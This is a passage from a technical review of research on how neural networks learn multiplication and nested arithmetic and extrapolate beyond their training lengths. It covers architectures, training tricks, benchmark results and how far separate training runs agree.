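The same two-layer architecture can solve the task when trained differently. Implicit chain-of-thought training starts with examples that include the partial products and running sums, then removes eight more tokens of this working in each pass through the data until only the problem and the answer remain. The trained model solved 100% of test problems without writing any steps.

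When Bai and colleagues examined this model, they found that it used earlier tokens as storage:

1. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each operand, and stores information about their product at the current token.
2. When the model is about to write an output digit, the second layer attends to the tokens that hold the products for that column.

They then tried a simpler remedy. While the model trained on final answers, they also trained two of its attention heads to predict the total in each column, carry included:

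loss = next-token loss + λ × mean squared error of the predicted totals

Adding the extra term, weighted by λ, raised accuracy to 99%, so two layers are enough to represent a solution. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the model's weights no longer lead towards the missing dependencies.

The paper gives no success rates across seeds, so it isn't clear whether an occasional run would succeed. The 12-layer result also doesn't mean that scale never helps, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

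### Spaces between the digits

A change of format can also make the middle digits learnable. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* trained six-layer models with 4.8 million parameters from scratch on a million products of two numbers from 0 to 9999. Operands were padded to four digits with leading zeros, and the models wrote the most significant digit first. The training data included extra problems with many carries.

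A single run without spaces between the digits reached 1% exact match, while three seeds with spaces, as in `1 2 3 4 * 5 6 7 8 = 0 7 0 0 6 6 5 2`, reached 89%, 80% and 78%. The models learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones last when the digits were spaced, but the middle digits never converged without spaces, even with twice as much training.

Every problem in training and testing had four digits per operand, so the result reflects learning at a fixed length and doesn't show how well the models would extrapolate to five digits.

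The researchers suggest that a space gives the model a separate position in which to work out the next digit. A transformer predicts each token from the vector of the token before it. Without spaces, the vector for one output digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next. With spaces, the vector for the space can specialize in predicting the digit that follows. But spaces also give the model more tokens to compute with, and they may help it line up the columns. The researchers propose putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer to separate these explanations.

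The vectors at these spaces also contain information about the carry. In the middle layers, they lie roughly on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. To check whether the model uses this information, the researchers patched vectors between pairs of problems that had different carries but almost always the same column sum.

For the thousands column, with carries of 10 and 5, the output digit changed to the digit implied by the other problem's carry in 46% of cases after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. In a further test with carry differences of several sizes, the digit shifted by the predicted amount at least 95% of the time, averaged over two seeds.

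In the next column up, patching the space before the digit had no effect until late in the network. The carry appeared first at the neighbouring space, where the model predicts the digit one place higher, and later at the digit's own space. In this column and the two above it, patching a single space only partially changed the digit.

Because the paired problems have equal column sums, the patched vector might hold the whole column total rather than only the carry. Testing pairs with different column sums could distinguish between these possibilities. Patching also doesn't show how the model computes the carry. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one and were most common in the middle columns, as they would be if the model computed the carry slightly wrong.

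### Is long-range dependency a mirage?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues. Wei argues that long-range dependency arises from writing the numbers as one long sequence and processing them with a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself.

The alternative is a grid for binary numbers. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ, which is 0 or 1. At each step, two things happen everywhere at once:

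- each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left;
- each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes half its value, rounded down, to the cell below.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column goes through these states, with the units first:

| Step | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
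| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 8 + 1 = 9. Each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, and no value exceeds 3, however long the numbers are. The grid adds at most one new product to a cell at a time, so column sums never build up.

Wei trained a cellular automaton with 321 parameters on single steps of this process, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then solved every test problem at lengths up to 4,096 bits. Success across ten seeds depended on the size of the network:

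| Parameters | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3 of 10 |
| 161 | 9 of 10 |
| 321 | 10 of 10 |
| 641 | 10 of 10 |

In most of the failed runs, the carries ended up in the wrong place.

The tests used only 50 random problems at each length above 16 bits, and such tests can miss faults like those of the Neural GPU. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), a few seeds of the Neural GPU extrapolated to 2,000 digits despite these faults. Wei's automaton is less likely to have such faults, because it rounds every value after each step and needs only a small local rule.

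Before this automaton starts, the grid already contains every product in its proper place, and training supplies the correct next state at each step. The automaton therefore learns to shift and carry but not to multiply digits. Wei did not test a decimal version, but expects it to need a more elaborate encoding while remaining local.

The two papers disagree less than Wei suggests. Bai and colleagues describe what happens when a transformer reads a sequence and trains on final answers, and Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real in that setting. The highest bit of a product still depends on bits throughout both operands. In the grid, their influence travels one cell per step, and Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency, so that part of the dispute is about definitions.

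Other evidence suggests that distance alone isn't the obstacle for transformers. Putting spaces between digits moves them further apart, yet it made 4-digit multiplication learnable. Conversely, Wei trained small transformers on the same grid, where every dependency is short. The models predicted single steps perfectly but failed completely when they had to repeat the step on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes this failure to softmax attention, which spreads differently over a larger grid.

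The successful methods are more alike in how they handle intermediate results. Implicit chain-of-thought stores products at earlier tokens, the extra loss gives the model a target for each column total, and spaces may give the model room to compute the carry. These three methods help at a fixed length. The methods that extrapolate, Cho and colleagues' scratchpad and Wei's grid, also keep every intermediate step the same size however long the numbers are, but in both cases the researchers designed the steps by hand.

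Ordinary training on final answers may also work with enough adjustments. Wei cites a 2024 study that raised accuracy on 5-digit by 5-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%, again at a fixed length, by carefully combining techniques of this kind:

- reversed output;
- more layers;
- a curriculum from short problems to long ones;
- balanced sampling of the training problems.

### Frontier models in 2026

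Large pretrained models are now much better at multiplying short numbers, but this can't count as length generalization because their training data is unknown. The most useful comparison is between answers with and without written reasoning.

Some large transformers can multiply two 4-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models ten solved examples and then asked for the product directly. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The researchers could not control how each provider ran its model, so these figures aren't meant as a ranking.

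Longer products are a different matter. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measure the difficulty of a problem by its arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both operands) × (non-zero digits in both operands)

For two N-digit numbers without zeros, C is 4N². Balter and colleagues fitted a curve of accuracy against C for each model. For problems typed as numerals and containing no zeros, the curves imply these accuracies:

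| Model | 3 × 3 digits (C = 36) | 4 × 4 (C = 64) | 5 × 4 (C = 81) | 5 × 5 (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 68% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 22% | 3% |

These estimates come from a fit that explains only about half to two thirds of the variation. Still, the drop is much steeper than for addition. Bie and colleagues found that most of the slightly older models they tested made a noticeable share of errors when adding 20-digit numbers.

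Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, making no errors up to C = 100. Its accuracy began to fall only around C = 360, the load of a product such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. It produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each set of problems, while the others took minutes. This suggests that it worked through the multiplication in writing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning because the models differ in other ways too. All of these models now have successors.

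Tools largely remove the difficulty. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy didn't drop significantly with length, because it usually ran a short Python script.

Teaching a pretrained model a particular multiplication method can make it worse at multiplying. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models on about a thousand worked solutions for each of three methods: column multiplication, splitting one operand into parts, and rounding followed by a correction. Across 432 comparisons per model, the smaller model improved on 1 and got worse on 113, while the larger improved on 4 and got worse on 117. A common error was leaving out a partial product. Fine-tuning on the style of worked solutions, without any particular method, also made the models worse, so the methods themselves may not be the cause.

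Pretrained models make different kinds of errors as they get larger. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), small models are more accurate on products that appear often in a large collection of web text, which suggests memorization. When larger models give a wrong answer, they more often still get the units digit right, and their accuracy drops more when a problem involves a carry. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models rely more on a procedure.

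Multiplication errors also differ from the close-carry errors in addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small pretrained models on 16,991 products. In the lower columns, wrong digits from the Qwen models mostly had the same parity as the right ones, such as a 4 instead of an 8. A wrong digit chosen at random would have the right parity 44% of the time. In the higher columns, the errors shifted towards digits that were off by one, as a wrong carry would produce. Bolton and colleagues infer that the models track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. In the small model that Bai and colleagues trained with implicit chain-of-thought, parity is also the largest single difference between the final vectors for the ten digits.

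## Nested expressions and operations on nested lists

A sum gets harder as its numbers get longer. A nested expression such as `((4*7)+2)` can also get harder because some operations depend on the results of others. Its depth is the largest number of operations nested inside one another. A single digit has depth 0, `(4*7)` has depth 1 and `((4*7)+2)` has depth 2. Depth generalization means correctly evaluating expressions nested more deeply than those in training.

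The length and depth of a nested expression can vary separately. Suppose every operation takes two operands and has its own pair of brackets. An expression with m operations on single digits then has 4m + 1 characters. With 15 operations, it always has 61 characters, but its depth can be anything from 4, if the operations form a balanced binary tree, to 15, if each operation sits inside the next.

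A long flat sum such as 3 + 5 + 1 + 8 tests only length, because no addition depends on the result of another. The nested sum `(1+(2+(3+4)))` has depth 3, but a model can still ignore the brackets and add the four digits in any order. Tests of depth therefore mix operations, such as addition and multiplication, that can't be flattened together into a single sum.

Researchers trained all the models in this section from scratch on synthetic problems.

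### Lists inside lists

Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, introduced what has become a popular test. Each problem is a list of single digits with an operator in front, and any item can be another such list. The operators are MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SM (the sum modulo 10), and the final answer is always one digit. The following expression takes three rounds:

| Round | Expression | Results |
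|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[SM 4 [MAX 2 [MIN 7 3 ] 1 ] [MED 8 1 5 ] ]` | MIN gives 3, MED gives 5 |
| 2 | `[SM 4 [MAX 2 3 1 ] 5 ]` | MAX gives 3 |
| 3 | `[SM 4 3 5 ]` | SM gives 12 mod 10 = 2 |

Some expressions need fewer rounds than their depth suggests. Nangia and Bowman's example, `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, equals 9 whatever the inner list contains, because no digit is larger than 9.

The average depth in their dataset, 9.6, isn't comparable with the depths in later studies, because the dataset represents each list as a tree that adds one item per level. Even a flat list of five digits is therefore several levels deep.

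The models trained on 90,000 problems and were tested on 10,000 from the same distribution, so the results measure in-distribution accuracy. A network given the correct tree for each expression reached 98.7%. An LSTM, which reads the tokens in order, reached at most 74.4%, even with eight times the width. An LSTM has a fixed-size memory but must keep track of every open list, so it has to store more as depth increases.

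Two other models had to infer the trees, and both did worse than the LSTM. Over four runs each, their accuracy averaged 60.7% and 57.6%, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.9 points. Although accuracy varied little between runs, the trees from different runs of the same model agreed with one another hardly more than random trees do. For one of the models, agreement with the correct trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

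A year later, the model in *Ordered Memory* (2019) reached 99.9% on ListOps and recovered the correct trees, with consistent results over three runs.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits depth

A transformer's layers run in order, and each can use only the results of earlier ones. If each layer evaluates one level of brackets, a six-layer model that has to answer immediately can evaluate at most six levels.

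A layer could handle two levels at once by memorizing combinations, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with depth. With single digits and addition and multiplication modulo 10, there are 200 expressions of depth 1, 88,000 of depth 2 and about 15.6 billion of depth 3. A model that memorizes some of them may do well at the trained depths but have no rule for deeper expressions.

A looped transformer avoids the limit by repeating its layers as often as the expression requires. Writing out intermediate results also works in principle, since the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. But having enough steps doesn't guarantee that the model will perform each one correctly. For instance, the accuracy of some of the looped models on binary addition collapsed at lengths just beyond those used in training.

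### Stacks, gates and the nearest match

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of network on 15 tasks, including modular arithmetic with brackets. They trained on inputs up to length 40 and tested on lengths 41 to 500. On the arithmetic task, the transformer scored 32.5%, while a recurrent network with a stack scored 96.1%. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits brackets because the last one to open is the first to close.

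Both figures are the best of ten seeds. This makes the transformer's failure more convincing, since no run did better than 32.5%, but we can't tell how often the stack network trains successfully. Delétang and colleagues also split the data by length, so the result doesn't show how much of the transformer's failure was due to depth.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) separated nesting depth from length in *The Neural Data Router*. They trained on depths up to 5 and tested on depths 7 and 8, with at most 50 tokens per expression in both sets. An arithmetic expression of depth 8 needs only 33 characters, so the test expressions could be deeper than the training expressions without being longer.

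One of their tasks was nested addition and multiplication modulo 10. The other was a version of ListOps in which a problem of depth 7 requires seven levels of evaluation, which rules out shortcuts like the one in the MAX example.

Their model, the Neural Data Router, repeats one layer and makes two changes to it. The first is a copy gate:

new vector = g × (layer's output) + (1 − g) × (old vector)

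The model computes the gate g, which has values between 0 and 1, from the output of attention. When g is 0, the token's vector passes through unchanged, so the model can delay an outer operation until it has computed the operands. Csordás and colleagues started the gate's bias at −3, which makes g about 0.05 early in training, so the model at first leaves most vectors nearly unchanged.

The second change makes attention prefer the nearest match. If pⱼ is the probability that token j matches what the current token is looking for, then:

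weight of token j = pⱼ × Π (1 − pₖ), over all tokens k that are nearer than j

If two matches are equally good, with p = 0.9, and nothing else matches, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.09. The rule depends on which match is nearer, not on the number of tokens in between, so it applies equally to short and long expressions.

At the trained depths, every model in this table had an accuracy of at least 98%. At depths 7 and 8, they differed widely:

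| Model | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 74 ± 2% | 71 ± 3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 82 ± 6% | 57 ± 4% |
| Transformer | 47 ± 1% | 74 ± 3% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 77 ± 4% | 79 ± 4% |
| Transformer, absolute and relative positions, copy gate | 80 ± 16% | 90 ± 6% |
| Neural Data Router | 98 ± 1% | 99 ± 1% |

Csordás and colleagues describe their baseline transformers as Universal Transformers, which also repeat a shared layer. Repetition alone was therefore not enough.

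A model with the gate but without nearest-match attention had the widest spread in the table, 16 points. The plain transformer had an even wider spread on a simpler task, in which the model applies a chain of functions to one of eight symbols. With the functions in reverse order, its accuracy at the trained lengths was 82 ± 39%. If the 39 is a standard deviation, four perfect runs and one at chance (12.5%) would give almost exactly these figures.

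The trained router's attention and gates often followed the structure of the problem. In one ListOps example, the router first processed two innermost lists in parallel, then started a MIN once the result of the MAX inside it was ready. The result of the MAX appeared at the operator's position five steps before the result of the MIN. One level of brackets can therefore take several layers, and one layer per level is the minimum for a model that doesn't merge levels.

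### A transformer that counts brackets

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a much smaller model to evaluate the most deeply nested operations in each pass and then repeat. After training at depths 1 and 2, it achieved perfect scores at depth 30.

To find those operations, the model counts brackets from both ends. The forward count at a token is the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets up to and including that token. The backward count is the number of closing brackets minus opening ones from that token to the end. For `((2+3)*4)`:

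| Token | `(` | `(` | `2` | `+` | `3` | `)` | `*` | `4` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backward count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pass then has four steps:

1. The model selects the tokens whose larger count equals the maximum in the expression, here `(2+3)`. If they form several separate groups, it treats each group on its own.
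2. Within a group, attention adds up the vectors of the operands and the operator and stores the total at the operator's position.
3. The MLP acts as a lookup table. Given one 2, one 3 and a plus sign, it returns 5.
4. The 5 replaces the operator, and the other tokens in the group become zeros. A gate keeps everything outside the group unchanged.

The first pass reduces the expression to `(5*4)`, and the second reduces it to 0, since 20 mod 10 = 0. The model stops when it finds no more brackets, so the number of passes equals the depth. In the ListOps example above, the model couldn't evaluate MED until the second pass, because MED isn't at the deepest level, but it would still need three passes in total.

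For Boolean expressions, which combine true and false with AND, OR and NOT, Ito and colleagues set the counting and attention weights by hand and prove that the resulting model correctly evaluates valid expressions of any depth. They did train the MLP in this version, on the eight possible single operations, but a fixed table would also work.

The Boolean model has 280 parameters. Going by the layer sizes, 7 of them determine how each kind of token counts towards depth, 56 control attention, and 217 belong to the MLP.

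### Learning from depths 1 and 2

Ito and colleagues then trained the same design from random weights on arithmetic, Boolean expressions and ListOps, using ten seeds per task. Each seed fixed both the initial weights and the data order. The training data included every problem of depth 1. It also included every problem of depth 2 for arithmetic and Boolean expressions, but only a fresh random sample of them in each round of training for ListOps.

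| Task | Parameters | Runs that converged | Accuracy at depths 3–30 | Average tokens at depth 2 | Average tokens at depth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10 | 8,509 |
| Boolean | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 9 | 2,748 |
| ListOps, 2 or 3 items per list | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 11 | 18,376 |

They tested 100 problems at each depth. Their test increases length and depth together, unlike the Neural Data Router's test. The average arithmetic expression at depth 30 is nearly 900 times as long as the average at depth 2.

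The two failed runs didn't converge in training, and every model that converged extrapolated perfectly. Training loss was therefore enough to identify the good runs, unlike in the addition experiments. One failure in ten runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%.

Success also depended on how Ito and colleagues trained the discrete parts of the model. The model rounds its counting and attention weights to whole numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. They used a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Training was much less stable with Gumbel-Softmax, another common method, and models did not reliably reach the exact solution.

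They also had the impression that training converged more consistently across seeds on CPUs, probably because the arithmetic is deterministic. They present this as an anecdote, but it fits the evidence that rounding differences alone can make runs diverge.

As a comparison, they trained standard looped transformers on the same problems with three position encodings and five seeds each. At test time they told these models the true depth, so that each would run for the right number of passes. The ranges below cover the three encodings and include only runs that reached 95% at both training depths:

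| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Runs that fitted depths 1 and 2 | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 3 of 15 | 10–23% | 0–5% |
| Boolean | 50% | 13 of 15 | 50–61% | 12–48% |
| ListOps | 10% | 3 of 15 | 37–43% | 7–12% |

Even with fully bracketed expressions and the right number of passes, an ordinary looped transformer failed at the first nesting depth not seen in training. But the comparison favours Ito and colleagues' own model, because the looped models trained for the same number of epochs and most had not converged by then. They don't claim that looped transformers can't learn the training depths.

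They also trained CRvNN, a recursive network with 521,611 parameters that learns the order in which to combine tokens. Its mean accuracy on ListOps over five seeds was 96% at depth 2 (standard deviation 6 points), 67% at depth 3 (19 points) and 17% at depth 10 (6 points). The runs differed most at depth 3, just beyond the training depths, and nearly all had failed by depth 10.

### Arithmetic on a graph of equations

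Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, replaced brackets with named variables. A problem might contain the equations x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, followed by others that use x₂₃. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The equations form a graph with one node per variable, and the depth of a node depends on how many earlier results it requires. A variable can appear in several later equations, whereas the result of a bracketed operation is used in only one other operation.

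The training graphs had up to 32 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every node had the right value. Models that had to give all the values directly failed on all but small graphs, even in-distribution.

Models that wrote out their steps solved nearly all graphs of the training sizes and did reasonably well up to about 40 nodes, but their accuracy then fell quickly. Independent errors at a constant rate per node can't explain this decline, because a model that solved 99% of 32-node graphs would still solve 96% of 128-node graphs. Some of these models copied the equations correctly but calculated the wrong values, so arithmetic was a common source of error.

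Altabaa and colleagues then built a looped transformer that computes the values internally, without writing them out. It combines four methods:

- The number of passes grows in proportion to the depth of the graph.
- During training, the model has to produce specified intermediate values after each pass.
- After each pass, the model converts its internal vectors to discrete symbols and back again, so that small errors can't build up.
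- Training sometimes replaces a computed value with a wrong one, and the model has to correct it in a later pass.

The intermediate targets enter the training loss as follows:

loss = Σₜ Σᵢ [depth(xᵢ) ≤ t] × (loss on the value of xᵢ after pass t)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After the first pass, the model must have the values that the problem states directly. After the second, it must also have the values that depend only on those, and so on.

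With the first two methods, the looped model extrapolated further than the models that wrote out their steps, but its accuracy slowly fell on larger graphs. Discrete symbols helped considerably, and all four methods together gave nearly perfect results at every size up to 128 nodes. The repeated block needed four layers to learn to correct errors, while two were enough without error correction.

These results come from each method's best configuration after a search over settings. Altabaa and colleagues also picked the best of several seeds to examine the internal computation. The model they picked had no error correction and solved 99.98% of the out-of-distribution graphs. The results show what the methods can achieve but do not include a success rate across seeds.

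In that model, the first layer copies the names of the variables in an equation, and the second uses those names to find the variables' values elsewhere in the problem. The final MLP adds the values using periodic functions, similar to how the Clock solution performs modular addition. Variable names serve the same purpose here as index hints do in addition. The training graphs used names chosen at random from all 128, so larger graphs didn't introduce new ones.

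### How much is left to learn

In 28 of 30 runs from random weights, Ito and colleagues' model learned which tokens are brackets, how to bring operands and operators together, and the result of each single operation. None of this changes with depth, so the model's perfect scores don't mean that it learned how to handle depth from training. Problems of depth 1 already contain every entry in the lookup table, and the depth-2 problems were meant to teach the model to count brackets.

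Even the counting is a small problem, because the model only has to assign +1, −1 or 0 to each kind of token, which leaves 3⁷ = 2,187 possibilities for Boolean expressions. Once it has the right values, the fixed parts of the design find the deepest operations, isolate them, insert the results and stop at the right time, so generalization to greater depths follows from the architecture.

Ito and colleagues gave the model other help too. During training, they used the true depth to set the number of passes, and the targets specified where the answer should appear. In ListOps, they added an empty token after every closing bracket because neighbouring lists would otherwise have merged into one group.

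The design also restricts which problems the model can solve. It requires full brackets, so it can't evaluate `2+3*4`, which depends on knowing that multiplication comes first. It also can't do subtraction, because attention adds the operands' vectors together and loses their order, making `(7-2)` and `(2-7)` look the same. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't directly support long addition with carries, so it doesn't solve the instability of addition models.

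The number of different functions a model could learn that fit the training data helps to explain this instability. Ito and colleagues' design allows hardly any, unlike an ordinary transformer trained on short sums, so the runs that fit the data agree. CRvNN allows far more, and its runs differed widely at depth 3.

The Neural Data Router lies in between. Its attention favours nearby matches and its gates can delay operations, but it has to learn when to open the gates and what to look for. Its 98% at depths 7 and 8 is therefore better evidence of learned depth generalization than a perfect score at depth 30 from a model whose architecture allows almost no other behaviour, although it covers a much shorter range. In the graph experiments, the intermediate targets supplied the order of the steps, so the model had to learn only how to carry out each one.

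Adding Ito and colleagues' components to an ordinary looped transformer one at a time, with many seeds at each stage, would show more clearly how much of the procedure the model learns itself. If the model extrapolated with only the bracket counts added, it would have learned most of the procedure. If it extrapolated only after the researchers also restricted its attention to the deepest brackets, they would have supplied the decisive step.

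## Changes to training that make runs agree more

Ito and colleagues' runs agreed because the model's design left little for training to determine. Researchers have also tried to make runs agree by changing how they train more general models. A change to training can raise the share of runs that extrapolate, or it can narrow the spread between runs, which isn't always an improvement because runs also agree when they all fail.

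When runs either succeed or fail, a higher success rate can even widen the spread. Suppose successful runs score 90% on long sums, failed runs score 10%, and a share p of the runs succeed. The standard deviation across runs is then 80 × √(p(1 − p)) points:

| Success rate p | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 |
| 90% | 82% | 24 |
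| 100% | 90% | 0 |

Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% would be a large improvement, but it would make the recipe look less stable.

A change to training can improve results without making runs agree more. In the sorting experiments, a slightly larger initial scale in the second layer improved both results and agreement, raising the share of two-stage runs from 26% to 100%. When Cai and colleagues trained models on addition together with longer related tasks, the best runs could add longer numbers, but the five seeds still differed widely.

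### Regularization and model size

Regularization techniques discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. They include dropout and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Zhou and colleagues tested whether stronger regularization would reduce the variation between their addition runs.

Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 made good extrapolation slightly more likely, but models with a weight decay of 0.000001 or 1.0 could still reach about 80% on 100-digit sums. A dropout rate of 0.2 severely harmed extrapolation, while a rate of 0.1 made no significant difference. The ten FIRE runs that differed so much had already used a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, so there was little room for improvement through better regularization.

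Increasing the model from 25 million to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce the variation either. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, more than the largest model did. A 2-million-parameter model got worse as sums got longer, which suggests it lacked capacity. These size comparisons use the best of five runs, so luck may account for some of the differences.

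Five runs are also too few to measure a change in spread. If accuracy is normally distributed, the standard deviations of two sets of five runs must differ by a factor of about three for the difference to be significant in a standard test. A larger model could therefore have halved the spread without the change being detected.

The later finding in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that success becomes more common with size seems to conflict with this, but the two studies differ in several ways:

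| | Zhou and colleagues | *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | FIRE and three others | RoPE |
| Longest training sums | 40 digits | 35 digits |
| Longest test sums | 100 digits | 40 digits |
| Parameters | 2 million to 268 million | Roughly 0.3 million to 40 million |
| Runs per size | 5 | 200 |
| Measure | Best run and visible spread | Share of runs above 20% exact match |

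The later study's parameter range is an estimate that assumes feed-forward layers of the usual width. If it is right, that study mostly covers growth from very small models to about the size where Zhou and colleagues began their main comparison. Their 2-million-parameter model also seemed too small. Position encoding also matters, because the larger model did better with RoPE and worse with FIRE. As the table of invented success rates shows, success can become more common without the spread shrinking.

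### Varying the number of passes

Kuo and colleagues found a change that does narrow the spread, in looped transformers trained on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits. They used 32 seeds per method and tested each run at nine lengths from 20 to 60 digits. The model repeats a block of three layers and has no positional encoding. Before each pass, it adds the original token vectors back in:

H⁽ᵗ⁾ = Block(H⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + H⁽⁰⁾)

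Here H⁽ᵗ⁾ stands for the token vectors after t passes. The standard deviation of accuracy at a given length averaged 8.7 points with 20 passes for every sum and 12.2 points with one pass per digit. When Kuo and colleagues raised the fixed number of passes from 10 to 15 and then 20, mean accuracy on longer sums improved, but the runs differed more.

Fixing one seed did not make runs agree more. With 20 passes, the standard deviation stayed at about 9 points whether all runs shared their initial weights or their data order. With one pass per digit, it rose from 12.2 to about 16 points in both cases. The rise may be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from 32 runs can easily be off by a fifth. The chosen weights may also have been unusually sensitive to data order, and the chosen order to the weights. None of the experiments fixed both seeds, so they don't show how much variation comes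 from rounding on the graphics processor.

Kuo and colleagues trace the instability to a fixed link between the length of a sum and the number of passes. With one pass per digit, training checks the answer to a 12-digit sum only after exactly 12 passes. The model can therefore learn a computation that gives the right answer after 12 passes but not after 11 or 13. Many computations satisfy this check on short sums, but only some of them extrapolate to longer ones.

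Their first remedy is to vary the number of passes at random. For a sum with n digits, the training program draws a whole number from −5 to 5 and adds it to n, keeping the result between 1 and 20. A 12-digit sum then gets from 7 to 17 passes. Mean accuracy on long sums rose from 22.1% to 30.9%, and the standard deviation fell from 9.9 to 5.9 points. (The 9.9 is lower than the 12.2 above because it was calculated after averaging each run over all test lengths, which evens out some differences.) Widening the range to ±10 still reduced the spread, but typical accuracy was lower than with ±5.

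Randomly varying the number of passes around a fixed value of 20 reduced the standard deviation from 7.4 to 4.7 points but left mean accuracy at 34.2%.

A simplified model of the gradient offers one explanation. Let G_k be the gradient when training checks the answer after k passes, and split it into a part Ḡ shared by nearby numbers of passes and a remainder ξ_k:

G_k = Ḡ + ξ_k

Suppose each remainder has length at most B and any two have a dot product of at most ρB², where ρ is between 0 and 1. If m numbers of passes are equally likely, then:

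‖average gradient − Ḡ‖² ≤ B² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With m = 11 and ρ = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.27B², so averaging removes much of what is specific to one number of passes. This would make runs more alike, but the shared direction Ḡ might not lead to a solution that extrapolates.

Kuo and colleagues tested the explanation by averaging the loss over the whole window at every training step instead of choosing the number of passes at random. The standard deviation fell further, to 3.9 points, so checking the answer after several nearby numbers of passes is enough to make runs agree more, even without randomness. But mean accuracy was 27.6%, about three points lower than with a random number of passes.

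### Learning when to stop

The second remedy, called RL-Halting, learns how many passes to use. Training on one problem works as follows:

1. After each pass t, the model averages its token vectors. A single linear layer turns the average into rₜ, the probability of stopping now if it hasn't stopped already.
2. The probability of stopping at pass t is therefore rₜ × (1 − r₁) × … × (1 − rₜ₋₁). Any remaining probability goes to pass 20.
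3. The training program draws a stopping point from these probabilities and computes the loss only at that pass. This loss updates the transformer.
4. If the loss is lower than a running average of recent losses, the stopping layer makes that choice more likely in future. If it is higher, the choice becomes less likely.
5. A small bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, keeps the model from settling on one number of passes.

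For example, if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities of stopping at the first three passes are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.225. At test time, the model uses the most probable number of passes, up to 30.

Kuo and colleagues compared the methods on addition and on three other tasks, with 18 seeds for each of the others. One task involved balanced brackets, another required listing the distinct symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance, and the last was copying. "Best-pass accuracy" uses the correct answer to pick the best number of passes for each problem, while "own-rule accuracy" uses only the method's stopping rule:

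| Task | Passes in training | Best-pass accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Own-rule accuracy | Longest length with a mean best-pass accuracy of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 | 17.8% | 25 |
| Addition | n | 22.1% | 9.9 | 14.3% | 20 |
| Addition | n ± 5 | 30.9% | 5.9 | 29.6% | 25 |
| Addition | Learned | 45.0% | 2.7 | 39.2% | 30 |
| Brackets | 20 | 84.6% | 23.8 | 51.8% | 30 |
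| Brackets | n | 66.6% | 33.3 | 34.2% | 25 |
| Brackets | n ± 5 | 88.2% | 18.7 | 85.4% | 35 |
| Brackets | Learned | 97.5% | 3.6 | 93.2% | 60 |
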